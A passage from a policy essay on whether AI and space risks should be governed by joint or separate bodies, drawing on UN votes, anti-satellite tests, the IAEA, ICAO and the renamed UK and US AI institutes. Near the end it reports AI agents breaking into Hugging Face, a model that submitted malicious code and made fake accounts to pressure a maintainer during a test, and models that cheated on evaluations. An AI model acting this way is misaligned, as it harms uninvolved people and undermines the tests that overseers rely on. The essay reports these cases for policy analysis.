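Russia was more successful on the civilian track, where it didn't need consensus. In November, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved Russia's draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These are UN figures reported by EconoTimes; Russian accounts give 42 abstentions. Kommersant reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text.

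The draft supports the UN's new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI and confirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. It also calls for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty". It was contentious partly because of how Russia pursued it. The Dialogue's co-chairs had written a summary of the July meeting on their own responsibility, but Russia wanted governments to take stock of the first year's work in an intergovernmental text. Critics accused Russia of quoting selectively from the summary and creating parallel negotiations, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

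Moving from the Dialogue to the Second Committee meant Russia could turn selected points from a summary nobody had voted on into a resolution, and needed only a simple majority to pass it. The committee's focus on development also helped, because governments that wanted better access to AI had a reason to support the text whatever they thought of Russia. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in making the rules.

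The objections EconoTimes reports were largely about procedure:

- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before proper discussions had begun.
- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus.
- The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

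Ireland's complaint resembles Busch's point about precedent. The process Ireland had in mind was probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, where Russia could cite any wording that passes in 2026.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, replied that his delegation had removed the most problematic passages and hadn't meant to split the consensus on AI. He accused Western governments of using procedural tricks to delay decisions. Some of their objections probably masked disagreements about technology transfer and the concentration of AI in a few companies. But Mexico, which voted for the draft, also asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue, so the concern about procedure wasn't just a Western excuse.

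The victory was fairly weak. Russia won 58 per cent of the yes and no votes, but only 41 per cent of UN members supported it. The Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote in 2025, and an instrument meant to support them has now divided the Assembly's members. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

### Which moves crossed between safety and security?

The relevant division for space is between COPUOS and the disarmament forums. The UN has no separate bodies for AI accidents and misuse, so the relevant division for AI is between the civilian and military tracks. The five episodes can be sorted as follows.

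| Episode | Forums in play | Did the move cross the division? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty on space weapons | CD, expert groups, Assembly working group | No, all deal with security |
| EU code of conduct | COPUOS, CD, talks outside the UN | Partly, because the code covered both subjects |
| Working groups on space threats | CD and competing Assembly groups | No, all deal with security |
| Russia's proposal on military AI | Disarmament Commission, CCW, REAIM, a possible new group | No, all deal with military AI |
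| Russia's draft on AI governance | Global Dialogue, Second Committee | No, both deal with civilian AI |

The division deserves much of the blame only in the code of conduct case, and even there the EU bypassed the bodies on both sides instead of using one against the other. In the other four cases, governments could choose among several forums on the same side of the division. Even if the UN had merged COPUOS with the CD, Russia and Britain could still have asked the General Assembly for rival working groups.

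Many of these forums, including the First and Second Committees, the Disarmament Commission and the working groups on space, are already part of the General Assembly or answer to it. Russia could move AI from a Dialogue the Assembly had created to one of the Assembly's committees without leaving the institution. A joint AI agency with several departments, some deciding by vote and others by consensus, could invite forum shopping in the same way.

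States do move issues across the division. In the clearest case, France used misuse risks in September 2026 to bring loss of human control before the Security Council. The American campaign against destructive anti-satellite tests is more ambiguous. These tests produce debris, and COPUOS had already adopted a weak guideline on destroying objects in orbit. In 2022 the United States instead sponsored a disarmament resolution in the General Assembly against such tests when they use missiles launched from Earth. Raju reports that the resolution passed with 155 votes in favour, and that by 2023, 37 states had pledged not to conduct such tests. China and Russia voted against the resolution, India abstained, and none of the three made the pledge.

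So taking an issue across the division can be constructive. The American resolution let a large group of states commit to more than COPUOS had agreed on, though it didn't restrain the other countries that had tested these weapons. France's move brought the Council risks that the civilian track could discuss but not act on.

The subjects overlap enough that governments could take issues from one forum to the other more often. The *2025 Outer Space Security Conference Report* (Mai and Mathe, 2025) says that the head of the UN's space office described the work in Vienna and Geneva as "two sides of the same coin". One reason governments rarely switch forums may be that they would gain little. The major space powers have a veto in both places, so a state that can't get a limit on weapons past the United States in Geneva can't do so in Vienna either.

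Separate AI bodies might not share that feature. Suppose a safety body could open an investigation by majority vote, while a security body needed consensus. If a company's AI agents broke into a system in another country, the victim's government would want to call it an accident so that a majority could demand the logs. The company's government could call it a suspected attack and insist on the security body, where it had a veto. It might be impossible to prove either government wrong in the first few days, when investigators most need the logs. If both bodies had the same rule for opening a case, governments would have much less reason to fight over the label, though differences in confidentiality or punishment could still lead them to prefer one body.

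## What falls between separate bodies?

Two separate bodies may both claim a case, or both leave it alone. A cross-domain gap is a source of harm that neither body handles, because each treats it as the other's business or as outside its mandate. Weapons tests that leave debris in orbit and the military exemptions in AI law look like examples, but governments can use a missing mandate as an excuse for not acting. How they acted when a body did have the authority is a better guide to whether the mandate is the real obstacle than their statements about it.

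### Three missile tests

A state tests a destructive anti-satellite missile by shooting down one of its own satellites. The missile is a weapon, so it is a matter for disarmament bodies. The fragments can hit anyone's satellite, including the testing state's, so they are also a safety problem.

The figures below come from three 2024 papers by Secure World Foundation, an American research group: *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing*, *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* and *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing*. Trackable pieces are those larger than about 10 centimetres.

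| Test | Height | Trackable pieces | Time in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | 3,536 | Decades |
| India, March 2019 | About 300 km | 130 | More than three years |
| Russia, November 2021 | 470 km | More than 1,800 | About 67 pieces left by February 2024 |

Height explains much of the difference in lifetimes, because there is very little air drag at 865 kilometres. Indian officials said that all the debris from their test would come down within 45 days. But the collision threw some pieces above 1,000 kilometres, and the debris took over three years to clear. Debris from the Russian test came down sooner than forecast. SpaceNews quoted a member of the US squadron tracking it, who expected it to take until about 2033 to re-enter. He added that solar activity could change this, and it probably sped up re-entry by swelling the atmosphere and increasing drag.

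The Chinese test did the most lasting damage. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025), that test and an accidental 2009 collision between two satellites together more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 kilometres. Operators have to avoid the fragments of both, even though only the test was deliberate. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from tests by China, India, Russia and the United States, 2,773 of them still in orbit.

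SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* notes that the Russian test endangered the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian. Russia's foreign ministry denied that the debris threatened anyone.

### What the two sides of the UN did

COPUOS could write rules about debris but had no mandate to limit weapons. In June 2007, five months after the Chinese test, its members endorsed the debris guidelines, including the weak one on deliberate destruction. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2007) shows that they also argued about how far the committee could go. Some delegations raised the danger from states destroying satellites on purpose. Others replied that weapons in space might be a greater danger than debris. One wanted the legal subcommittee to help prevent an arms race, while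 another said disarmament belonged in the First Committee and the Conference on Disarmament. Several suggested a "practical mechanism" for coordinating with those two bodies, but the committee agreed only to keep discussing peaceful uses the following year.

The engineers had similar trouble. China was due to host the space agencies' debris committee in April 2007 but postponed the meeting, perhaps because it expected criticism, according to UPI's *China meeting on space waste delayed* (2007). Some participants thought the meeting might also have revealed that China's own debris experts had known little about the test's effects. When the agencies met later that year, NASA's chief debris scientist gave a blunt account of the damage, but only to the heads of delegation, SpaceNews reported. One participant had told reporters that it was important to keep China in the group. Restricting the audience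 may have helped to do that, but it also kept the frankest discussion of the debris out of the wider meeting.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since used the safety body to deflect criticism. It answered American complaints about debris by citing China's work in COPUOS and saying that the United States had created more than 40 per cent of the large pieces in orbit.

The disarmament bodies had the mandate that COPUOS lacked. Kaiser (2007), in *Chinese Anti-Satellite Weapons*, found no detailed binding rules on such weapons, and the CD could have negotiated some if its members had been willing. But the United States, the loudest critic of the Chinese test, said at the time that no new treaties were needed (*China's Anti-Satellite Test Widely Criticized, U.S. Says No New Treaties Needed*). A year later it shot down one of its own satellites, leaving about 175 trackable pieces of debris.

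### The resolution of 2022

On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to commit not to carry out destructive anti-satellite tests with missiles launched from Earth. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions (UN General Assembly voting record). Via Satellite (2022) lists the opponents as Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. The resolution isn't binding, but it was the first of its kind (Foye and Rosa Hernández, 2022, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*).

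The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) came from the First Committee, but it justifies the commitment not to conduct such tests mainly by the harm that debris does. It describes the measure as "aimed at preventing damage to the outer space environment" and as a contribution to preventing an arms race. It also welcomes the work of both COPUOS and the CD. A security committee was therefore able to act on a safety problem without a new institution or a change to its mandate.

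It could have done so in any autumn after the Chinese test. It took 15 years mainly because governments, including the one that eventually sponsored the rule, didn't want it.

Some states still resist a ban on anti-satellite missile tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* attributes much of this resistance to concerns about missile defence. An interceptor that can hit a warhead above the atmosphere can usually hit a satellite in low orbit too, and the satellite is often the easier target because its path is predictable. A state may therefore see limits on anti-satellite missiles as limits on its missile defences. Others object that a ban on tests leaves states free to develop, deploy and use the weapons.

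The same essay argues that states would lose little by giving up such tests. The debris threatens the tester's own satellites, rivals already know roughly what its missiles can do, and the tester can check those missiles with missile defence trials and simulations. If that is right, the United States gave up little by making its pledge, so the pledge is weaker evidence of restraint. The prospect of a ban can even prompt a test. Secure World Foundation thinks India probably tested its missile largely to make sure that any future ban would treat India as an established power.

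The 2022 resolution shows that the UN can fill a gap in its rules, but not that the states concerned will follow them. China, India and Russia all declined to support it. A smaller gap remains in monitoring, because the UN has no tracking network of its own. The fragment counts above come from a catalogue that the American military maintains.

### Shared satellites and close approaches

Secure World Foundation found that only non-destructive methods, such as jamming, are in use in current conflicts, although missile tests attract the most attention. These methods leave no debris for COPUOS to discuss, and the 2022 resolution doesn't apply to them.

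Gaps between separate bodies are a particular problem for satellites that serve both soldiers and civilians. *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that companies' satellites play a growing part in wars, which raises the question of whether they are lawful targets. The laws of war offer an answer for each attack, but they don't help a hospital or a wind farm arrange a backup connection beforehand. COPUOS could encourage that as a safety measure, but its members left even the draft guideline on unauthorised access to satellites out of their 2019 guidelines.

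Close approaches are harder because the satellite's purpose may be unknown. The Space Review describes what appears to be a smaller companion to a Chinese satellite, TJS-3, manoeuvring 100 to 200 kilometres from it. A satellite that can approach another, such as a debris-removal craft, could also ram it. The article argues that China's programme goes beyond what inspection or debris removal would require, but that is a judgement about intentions.

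Western governments are developing similar spacecraft. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that France planned to launch two small satellites in 2026, one to observe and one to approach other satellites and take unspecified action against them. French officials regard this as "active defense", though the operators of the targeted satellites might disagree.

A rule could avoid the question of purpose by requiring notice before any satellite comes within a set distance of someone else's. COPUOS could adopt this rule to prevent collisions, and the working group on preventing an arms race in space could adopt it to prevent misunderstandings, but neither has. Each might claim that the other is the proper forum, but a military that wants to inspect a rival's satellite has a stronger reason to resist the rule, because notice would give the rival time to hide what the military wanted to see.

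### What AI law leaves out

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same product to hospitals and to an army, the product must still meet the Act's requirements, but the army's use of it is exempt. According to the Act's preamble, national security remains the responsibility of member states, and international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI.

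The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence completely. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided these comply with international law, including human rights law. The organisation's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its remit, so the negotiators could hardly have included it. The statute does not exclude national security, so the negotiators chose to allow that exemption.

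At the UN, the Panel and the Dialogue also exclude the military domain. The military talks have no equivalent of either body and no incident reporting system. This gap matters most for two kinds of harm.

The first gap is accidents in military AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Panel could write about it because a company had been running the test. If an army's cyber unit had run the same test and lost control of the same agents, the accident would have fallen outside the remit of the Panel, the EU's Act and the Council of Europe's convention, even though the company whose computers the agents entered would have suffered no less harm.

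Commercial models used by armed forces also fall between separate bodies. If a model tends to present guesses as facts when it summarises long documents, the Panel could report how this affects a doctor who relies on the summary, but not how it affects an intelligence officer choosing a target. If the officer's unit finds the fault first, it may classify the finding, and the doctor's hospital will go on using the model.

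### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute over such a model reached the American courts. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, asked the US government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems.

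On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

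The courts had to decide whether the government had used its powers lawfully. Nobody asked them whether Claude was reliable enough to help select targets, and no international body could have answered that question. The CCW's experts could discuss autonomous weapons in general, but they don't test products. The UN's civilian bodies couldn't examine a military use. It's even less clear which body would handle a government's surveillance of its own citizens, since surveillance isn't a weapon and governments can usually describe it as national security.

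The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A safety engineer might want the developer to have that ability, to repair a model that turns out to be faulty, but a commander can't easily rely on a system that its supplier might alter during an operation. A safety body and a security body assessing this ability separately could give the Pentagon opposite advice, each with good reasons.

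A serious argument for the government's position is that voters expect their elected government, not a private company, to decide which lawful missions the company's product may serve. But in this case the company's terms were the only outside limit under discussion, and the customer was strong enough to reject them.

### The critics of military exclusion

Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, who attended the UN's exchanges on military AI in June 2026, argue in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that treating military AI as a distinct domain is "increasingly difficult to justify", because armies use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, often from companies that sell to both markets. They also complain that the official sessions focused on the laws of war and paid little attention to human rights law. For instance, delegates mostly treated data as a technical input,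 without asking whether anyone had a legal right to collect the faces and phone records that go into a target list. Most of the large technology firms that supply armed forces took no active part.

Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* goes further, saying states shouldn't use defence or national security as "a blanket justification to bypass regulation". The campaign group wants a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including systems that only advise commanders, until there are international rules and effective safeguards. Siatitsa and Falchetta both work for Privacy International, so these are not two independent assessments of the meeting.

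Joris and colleagues want the military talks to build on existing AI rules. They cite the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and a 2024 General Assembly resolution that calls on states not to use AI that can't comply with human rights law. All three exclude military AI, wholly or in large part. The resolution, for example, covers only non-military systems. The principles might still suit armies, but governments have so far deliberately avoided accepting them for military use.

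The usual reply is that some rules already cover military AI. Most delegations in Geneva agreed that international law applies to it, and Russia has opposed new rules on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law is adequate. Armed forces also test their own equipment. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States isn't a party but conducts similar reviews, and a 2023 Pentagon directive required realistic testing of autonomous weapons before use.

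The reply is right about deliberate attacks on civilians, which are unlawful whatever the weapon. It is also reasonable to expect an army to care whether its weapons hit their targets, and it has better data on this than any outsider.

It is less convincing about accidents. A commander who took proper precautions and acted on a plausible but wrong recommendation may have broken no law, so there may be no trial to reveal the fault. Governments rarely publish their weapons reviews, and lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises a commander is a weapon that needs a review. Above all, the laws of war do not require an army that finds a defect in a commercial model to warn the model's other users, which the aviation reporting scheme would require.

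### Mandate or will?

A gap in mandate means that states would accept a rule but no body has the authority to adopt or apply it. A gap in will means that the states whose behaviour matters would refuse the rule in any forum. The two can look identical from outside because nothing happens in either case.

One way to test whether states lack the will to agree on a rule or only a place to do so is to look at how they acted in a body that already has the mandate. If they blocked the rule or stayed away, they lack the will. If no such body exists, the next best evidence is what they do at home. A state that already follows the rule, or something close to it, probably lacks only a place to agree on it with others. Statements about which forum is appropriate should count for little, because states can make them without committing to anything.

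| Possible gap | Body with a mandate | What the important states did | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive missile tests | First Committee, CD | China and Russia voted no, and India abstained | Will |
| Notice of close approaches | COPUOS, space working group | Adopted no such rule in either | Probably will |
| Defence in the Council of Europe's convention | None in that organisation | Its statute settled the matter in 1949 | Mandate |
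| Limits on American military use of commercial models | Congress, UN military talks | The US government refused limits and skipped the June exchanges | Will |
| Scientific review of military AI failures | None | Tightened the Panel's non-military clause in 2025 | Both |

The last case shows a weakness in the test. The Panel has no mandate to review military failures, probably because some governments made sure of that. A state that expects to dislike the findings can have a subject excluded from the body's mandate at the start, then cite the exclusion as the reason nothing can be done. So it helps to ask who wanted a limit as well as what it covers.

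A wider mandate wouldn't make armies hand over their records, but the Panel could still use court cases, journalism and companies' own tests, which don't require a defence ministry's cooperation. A mandate also forces reluctant governments to refuse in public, as the 2022 vote on missile tests did. No government has yet had to vote on whether armies should report faults in commercial AI models, and many might accept a narrow duty to tell the developer about a fault without revealing the mission.

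## How have joint and linked bodies performed?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) have each dealt with both accidents and deliberate harm for about half a century. Neither had to give up one task to do the other. But both exclude most military activity, and the IAEA has much stronger powers against some dangers than others. Joint meetings between separate UN space bodies have achieved much less.

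### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA works on safety (preventing accidents), security (preventing theft and sabotage) and safeguards (checking that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 178 member states. A 35-member board governs the agency, with 13 seats guaranteed to states with advanced nuclear technology. The board takes most decisions by majority vote, so no state has a veto.

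Safeguards bind states most tightly, because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. An additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access is optional, but it binds the states that join. Wasil and colleagues point out that the agency can't punish a state for a breach, but that its board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

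The safety rules are looser. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that obliges its parties to report any accident likely to spread significant radiation across a border. Parties to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety must submit reports on their civilian power plants for other parties to question, but they face no penalty for poor answers. The agency's detailed safety standards are voluntary except in projects it assists.

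After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to prevent large releases of radiation. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. The opposition was mainly about what the amendment would require of older plants, not about weapons.

On security, a convention on physical protection originally dealt mainly with nuclear material in international transport. Since 2016, an amendment has also required its parties to protect civilian nuclear facilities against sabotage. The agency's guidance on how to do this is voluntary.

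The IAEA has different secrecy rules for each task. When its experts review a power plant's operational safety at a government's invitation, their report becomes public after 90 days unless the government objects. Reports on a plant's defences against intruders stay confidential unless the government releases them. Safeguards inspectors must protect commercial secrets, and their detailed findings go to member states but often leak.

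#### What the agency leaves out

The agency doesn't inspect the weapons programmes of the nuclear powers. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. The physical protection convention doesn't cover material kept for military purposes, which includes most of the world's highly enriched uranium.

The accident reporting convention is broader. It applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", so a government would have to report a serious accident in a submarine's reactor if radiation might reach another country. Governments accepted this duty without letting anyone inspect their submarines. A narrow duty to report faults in military AI could follow this model.

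#### Safety work in a hostile country

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme that the IAEA had missed. Inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. By late 2006 the Council wanted to cut the agency's technical help to Iran. Ending all help would have increased the pressure on the government, but could have made Iranian nuclear sites more dangerous for workers and people living nearby.

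The Council's resolution 1737 therefore exempted help for safety, medicine and other humanitarian purposes. In March 2007 the IAEA board suspended 22 of 55 projects and let the rest continue. The exemption gave governments, within a joint body, the kind of separation that defenders of separate bodies want.

The exemption didn't prevent a later breakdown over inspections. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was again in breach. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran accused the agency of helping to bring about the attack and suspended cooperation. An AI agency that inspected data centres would face the same suspicion, because a list of a country's largest data centres would also help an enemy choose targets.

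Having one agency handle safety, security and safeguards has helped in another war. Russian troops occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022. That September the IAEA sent one mission to cover all three, and some of its staff stayed at the plant. Three separate agencies would each have had to negotiate access across the front line.

### The International Civil Aviation Organization

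The 1944 Chicago Convention created ICAO to make air travel safe and orderly, and ICAO took on security later. Hijackings became frequent in the late 1960s, and in 1974 ICAO's governing council adopted its first security standards as Annex 17 to the convention. States also negotiated treaties through ICAO that require them to prosecute or extradite hijackers.

ICAO's council adopts rules on both crash prevention and security by a two-thirds vote. In both areas, some rules are standards, which bind a state unless it notifies ICAO that its own practice will differ, and the rest are non-binding recommended practices. Governments have a strong reason to follow the standards, because other countries can otherwise refuse to let their airlines land. A nuclear power plant doesn't need foreign permission to operate, which may be why ICAO's safety rules are firmer than the IAEA's.

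ICAO audits how well states apply its safety and security rules, and keeps the two sets of results separate. It publishes countries' safety scores. It gives detailed security findings to the country concerned and much less to other governments, because a public list of airports with poor screening would help attackers.

| Task | What binds states | What is voluntary | Who normally sees the findings |
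|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Inspections under each state's agreement | Joining the additional protocol | Member states |
| IAEA safety | Reporting cross-border accidents, reviews of power plants | Most technical standards, expert visits | The public, for many expert visits |
| IAEA security | Protecting civilian material and facilities | Detailed guidance, expert visits | The state visited |
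| ICAO safety | Standards, unless a state declares a difference | Recommended practices | The public, in summary |
| ICAO security | Standards, unless a state declares a difference | Recommended practices | The state audited, with limited access for others |

The binding duties under the safety and security conventions apply only to states that have joined them.

#### From accident to crime

ICAO's rules for accident investigations already include the kind of referral duty that advocates of linked bodies want for AI. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. But if investigators even suspect deliberate interference, they must immediately inform the aviation security authorities. Their own investigation can continue alongside a criminal one.

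Such a low threshold would discourage reporting more in AI than in aviation, because an airline can't hide a crash, but a developer may be the only one who knows that an agent escaped.

#### The cockpit door

Crash prevention and security conflicted over cockpit doors. After the attacks of September 2001, ICAO required larger passenger aircraft to have doors that intruders couldn't force open. But a locked door is dangerous if the pilots lose consciousness. Manufacturers therefore gave cabin crews an emergency code that opens the door after a short delay, unless someone in the cockpit refuses.

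On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot waited until his captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Within days the European regulator recommended keeping at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. It later let airlines use other precautions if they had assessed the risk. The French investigators concentrated on pilots' mental health and on when doctors should break confidentiality to warn an airline or the authorities, and did not recommend changing the design of the cockpit door.

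Regulators therefore kept most of the protection against hijackers and looked for other ways to deal with a dangerous pilot. Two separate organisations might have reached the same compromise, but each would have had a reason to defend its own rule.

#### State aircraft

The Chicago Convention doesn't apply to state aircraft, which include military, customs and police aircraft. It does require governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft.

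After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, ICAO's members amended the convention in 1984 to say that states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In May 2025 the council relied on that amendment to find that Russia had broken its obligations in the case of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice.

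ICAO can therefore judge what armed forces do to airliners even though it has no authority over how they run their own aircraft. A civilian AI body could have a similar limit. If an army's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the body could examine that agent but would have no right to inspect the army's other systems.

None of this proves that a joint body works better than two separate ones, because both organisations have other advantages. They can decide by vote, and they offer their members something valuable, either nuclear technology or access to air routes. COPUOS and the Conference on Disarmament might have done better with the same advantages.

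### Joint meetings on space

The UN General Assembly's First and Fourth Committees, which receive the UN's work on disarmament in space and the peaceful uses of space respectively, held joint meetings on space in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. Each meeting lasted about half a day.

At the 2017 meeting, people from satellite companies and research groups gave presentations, and delegations then replied. The co-chairs' summary, the UN's *Joint panel discussion of the First and Fourth Committees* (2017), lists subjects including debris, traffic, missile defence, mining and the difficulty of telling civilian from military activities. Some governments wanted better coordination between COPUOS and the disarmament bodies, and many wanted more frequent joint meetings.

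Nobody submitted documents for consideration under the item, according to the First Committee's report, *International cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (UN General Assembly, 2017). The Assembly adopted a decision on the item that December (UN General Assembly, *Joint panel discussion of the 1st and 4rth Committees*, 2017), but this was probably a formality because the meeting had produced no proposal to act on.

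UN officials wanted more from the format, and before the 2019 meeting they circulated the UN's *Proposed concept note on the joint panel discussion*, which suggested joint groups of experts and an "outcome-oriented" session. They observed that disarmament talks had worked best when they could draw on specialists in peaceful uses. But the UN reported that delegates at the meeting again called for a binding treaty on space weapons, and that China promoted the draft treaty it had written with Russia.

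At the start of the 2022 meeting, Russia objected to hearing companies and academics before governments and complained that no panellist came from a developing country, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the joint ad hoc meeting* (2023). Cuba and Syria agreed. The co-chairs replied that they had asked the regional groups for names and received none.

One of the panellists, Wang Guoyu of the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought it might be impractical to divide the UN's work by intent, because the categories overlap on any given topic. A large group of satellites is generally a safety matter, for instance, but becomes a security matter if its operators use it for military operations. Wang called the joint meetings insufficient and proposed two additions:

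- regular meetings that also include the Sixth Committee, which deals with legal questions;
- a joint expert group on subjects such as space traffic and crisis management.

Portugal took note of the proposals, but most governments preferred to keep the existing division. Britain, speaking for more than 40 states, said the distinction between national security talks and peaceful uses was important. China wanted the joint meetings to play "a more effective role", but wanted to leave security to the disarmament bodies and safety to COPUOS. The chair of COPUOS suggested only that its officials might attend other bodies' meetings as observers.

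Britain did credit the meetings with one result, saying that calls at the 2019 meeting for new talks had led to two Assembly resolutions, the second of which created the working group on reducing space threats. But Britain had led the work on those resolutions, so it might have pursued them without the meetings. The working group also failed.

At a 2024 meeting, an incoming chair of COPUOS, Rafiq Akram, proposed regular information exchanges with the disarmament bodies, according to the UN's *We Are, We Were and We Will Remain Cooperative*. After nine years of joint meetings, even this modest link was still only a proposal. Bassem Hassan, who had chaired the UN's latest expert group on space weapons, told the meeting that states had enough technical and legal expertise but lacked the political will.

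Hassan's explanation seems right for weapons, but less so for exchanging information, which wouldn't commit anyone to a treaty. The joint meetings can't oblige anyone to act, so they are poor evidence against stronger links, such as aviation's duty to report suspected interference.

### The British institute after its change of name

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to build weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. If working on misuse tends to make a joint body pay less attention to accidents, the effect should be visible at this institute.

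#### An accident during a test for misuse

In July 2026, UK AISI had an accident while testing a misuse risk, namely how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and some of them acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

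UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. It then resumed most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, which usually deals with hostile attackers, helped with the changes.

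*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had acted as it did. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was more pronounced in Mythos 5.

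Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model apparently thought nobody would get hurt. They also warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor.

The institute published this investigation 20 months after changing its name, so its research on unintended behaviour clearly continued. Having both kinds of specialist in one place was useful, because the cyber team's test produced the problem that the alignment researchers then studied. A weakness of the arrangement is that the institute was investigating its own accident. Anthropic did a separate analysis, but it had made the model, so neither organisation was the kind of disinterested investigator that aviation tries to provide.

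#### The rest of its work

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists both the institute's close work with cyber and defence agencies and the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems act as people intend. Nine of the institute's staff appear in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers both malfunctions and malicious use.

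On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations". It saw no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had apparently assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. He wanted countries to adopt the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A security institute had warned the prime minister about accidents, and he made that warning central to his diplomacy.

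When the institute changed its name, it kept its work on accidents that could become catastrophes but moved away from everyday ones. For example, software trained on biased data might wrongly reject benefit claims from one ethnic group, harming people without anyone intending it.

### The American centre

The US government went further in June 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems.

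In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The test mainly measured security against outsiders, but also how reliably an agent does what its user wants.

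Later that year the centre reported that models had cheated in its tests. Some looked up the answers online, and some crashed a server instead of exploiting the weakness they were supposed to find. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, so the centre, too, was still doing some study of unintended behaviour. But it found the cheating while trying to measure skills accurately, whereas the British institute investigates misalignment as a danger in itself. The American case is therefore better evidence than the British one that a new mandate can reduce the attention given to accidents.

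### Small groups that cover both risks

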